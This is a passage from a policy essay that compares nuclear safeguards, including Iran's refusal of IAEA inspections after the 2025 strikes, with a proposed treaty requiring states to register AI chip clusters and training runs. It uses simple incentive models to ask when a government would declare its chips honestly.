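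Iran's complaint about leaks is better supported. In Sputnik International's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an Iranian spokesman objects that IAEA reports reach Western media before their official release. Reuters and the Associated Press described the confidential November report on the day member states received it, so someone leaked the report, but this does not show that anyone leaked raw inspection data.

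In July 2025 Iran passed a law that made inspections subject to approval by its top security council. UN sanctions returned that September. Eslami has since added conditions. In August 2026 he ruled out inspections of damaged sites without an agreed procedure for wartime (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). On 29 November he said that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks, and that the suspension of inspections was a security measure unrelated to secrecy (Rahman, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

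### The position in late 2026

In the latest quarter, the IAEA inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the IAEA's figure for that stock as 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

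The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Iran's ambassador replies that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also says it has not suspended its NPT commitments (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). In June, Iran signed a preliminary deal with Washington to end the war, and Grossi said any Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

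Iran might be hiding the surviving uranium to protect it from another attack, to keep the option of building a bomb, or both. Outsiders cannot tell Iran's motive from its refusal to admit inspectors. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but also gave it a stronger reason to conceal what was left.

### What made disclosure bearable

Continued access to civil nuclear technology gave some states a reason to stay within the safeguards system. The main nuclear exporters generally supply only countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. South Korea imports the uranium for its power stations, so a serious breach could have threatened its electricity supply. In Iran, inspectors still visit Bushehr, which runs on Russian uranium. That dependence may help explain why Iran treats Bushehr differently from its other sites, although it also has little to hide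 at a well-known plant that the attackers left intact.

Lenient treatment of early admissions also helped. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that the previous regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The Board informed the Security Council, but no sanctions followed. Romania and South Korea both disclosed small, finished experiments that they did not want to continue. Leniency may work less well for an active programme, because the state has to give up something valuable as well as admit a breach.

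Confidentiality makes routine reporting easier. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a state can refuse particular inspectors. But the agency has to tell its member governments enough for them to judge whether a state is complying, and it can't control what they do with the information. A firewall that binds only the inspectors would have the same weakness.

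### When inspection endangers the inspected

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other open to attack. In their model, state A wants to know whether state B is secretly arming. B can admit inspectors, which makes A more likely to detect cheating. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a war.

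An agreement is therefore possible only if detection is likely enough to deter B from cheating and inspections do not reveal so much that A would do better to attack. If the least openness that satisfies A is more than B can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

A simplified version of their condition for deterring B, which ignores the discounting of future gains, is

(λ + t(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

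Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before A can respond, and t is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding conflict, and A could offer B all of it as a reward for complying. G is how much better off B is after arming successfully than after being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 100, G is 500 and k is 5. B complies only if t is at least 39%. If openness that gives A more than a 30% chance of detection also makes an attack worthwhile, the two states can't agree. If trade or shared technology raises S to 200, the required detection probability falls to 14%, which leaves room for an agreement.

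Iraq is their main modern example. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors also needed access to his palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried about this, and most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to such places.

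This is strong evidence that Iraq had a reason other than hidden weapons to resist inspection. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. Their conclusion is less certain, because Iraq had lied for years, planned to resume its programmes and faced an American government that wanted a new regime.

States have sometimes found ways to verify arms agreements while limiting what they reveal. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators first considered inspections of almost any missile site but settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

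An independent inspectorate could also help by telling each side only whether the other had complied. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust an inspectorate that much.

### What a state would gain by declaring its chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. Before a monitored run, a state would have to provide the training code, data and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run.

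States would also have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, and how they are connected, with updates at least every 90 days.

Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify training compute thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The last two would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, so the example developer's run of 2×10^25 FLOP could go ahead if officials approved it. Scher and colleagues would ban it, so r equals 1 for a truthful declaration.

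A state that joined the proposed treaty could keep using its chips for permitted work and buy more from other members, while non-members would lose access. A member would also gain some assurance that its rivals were not training a dangerous model. But because these benefits come from membership, a state that declared most of its chips and hid the rest would keep the benefits unless it was caught.

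The main danger is that a register of chips is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips in declared places would make them easier to disable if a state broke the agreement. They see this as a deterrent, but it may also give a government that remembers the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites a reason to keep a few clusters off the register. Other countries would also be showing their training methods to inspectors from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

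Suppose the example developer's government wants the run to go ahead and values the model at $2 billion. If other states catch it hiding the run, it loses the model and faces sanctions that cost it $10 billion. The government complies if the probability of detection is at least 2/12, or about 17%.

| Terms for the government | Detection needed for an honest declaration |
|---|---|
| Ban on the run, $10 billion in sanctions if caught | 17% |
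| Exposing the site adds an expected $1 billion loss | 23% |
| As above, but detection also ends access to chips worth $8 billion | 14% |
| As in the second row, but with a 50% chance of approval for the run | 15% |

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that detection exposes the site as much as a declaration would. On these figures, access to chips could offset a moderate risk of attack, much as civil nuclear technology gave South Korea a reason to cooperate. But no plausible offer of chips would persuade a government that thought a declaration might lead to its overthrow.

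### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the proposed ban, in about a month. Spies and satellites might therefore be enough to enforce a much higher limit, but enforcing this one would depend heavily on honest declarations and inspections.

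Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Scher and colleagues count over 700 declared nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. Their chip register could include many companies and universities with no interest in advanced AI, since a set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to find all these owners to make an accurate declaration, and honest omissions would be common. Inspectors would need to treat an omitted cluster of 20 chips very differently from an omitted cluster of 10,000.

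Better software weakens a fixed compute limit over time, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now could match one that takes 3.6×10^25 FLOP today.

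The treaty would therefore probably have to lower its thresholds or restrict research into better methods, and Scher and colleagues propose powers to do both. This creates a ratchet effect between states. A government that registers its chips under one set of limits knows that stricter ones may follow, and it can't take back what its rivals have learned about where the chips are.

A single data centre can also serve many purposes, so counting its chips does not show whether a state is complying. Inspectors have to learn something about the work being done there, and the same building may hold military or intelligence projects. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is especially difficult when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread in both sectors. AI chips fit this description better than enrichment plants do.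 Technical verification could eventually confirm how chips were used without exposing the work, as the missile sensor did, but the equipment is not ready.

AI agreements have one advantage over nuclear safeguards, which is that hidden chips wear out and fall behind newer ones within several years, while Iran's hidden uranium will remain usable indefinitely. If states could reliably track new chips from the factory, an undeclared stock would gradually become less of a threat, although better software would slow this.

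States could begin by declaring only the sites that their rivals can already see. These declarations would reveal little new information, and governments could practise inspections before extending them to smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues discuss a version in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s first and those with more than 10,000 a month later. They warn that the delay would give governments more time to hide chips.
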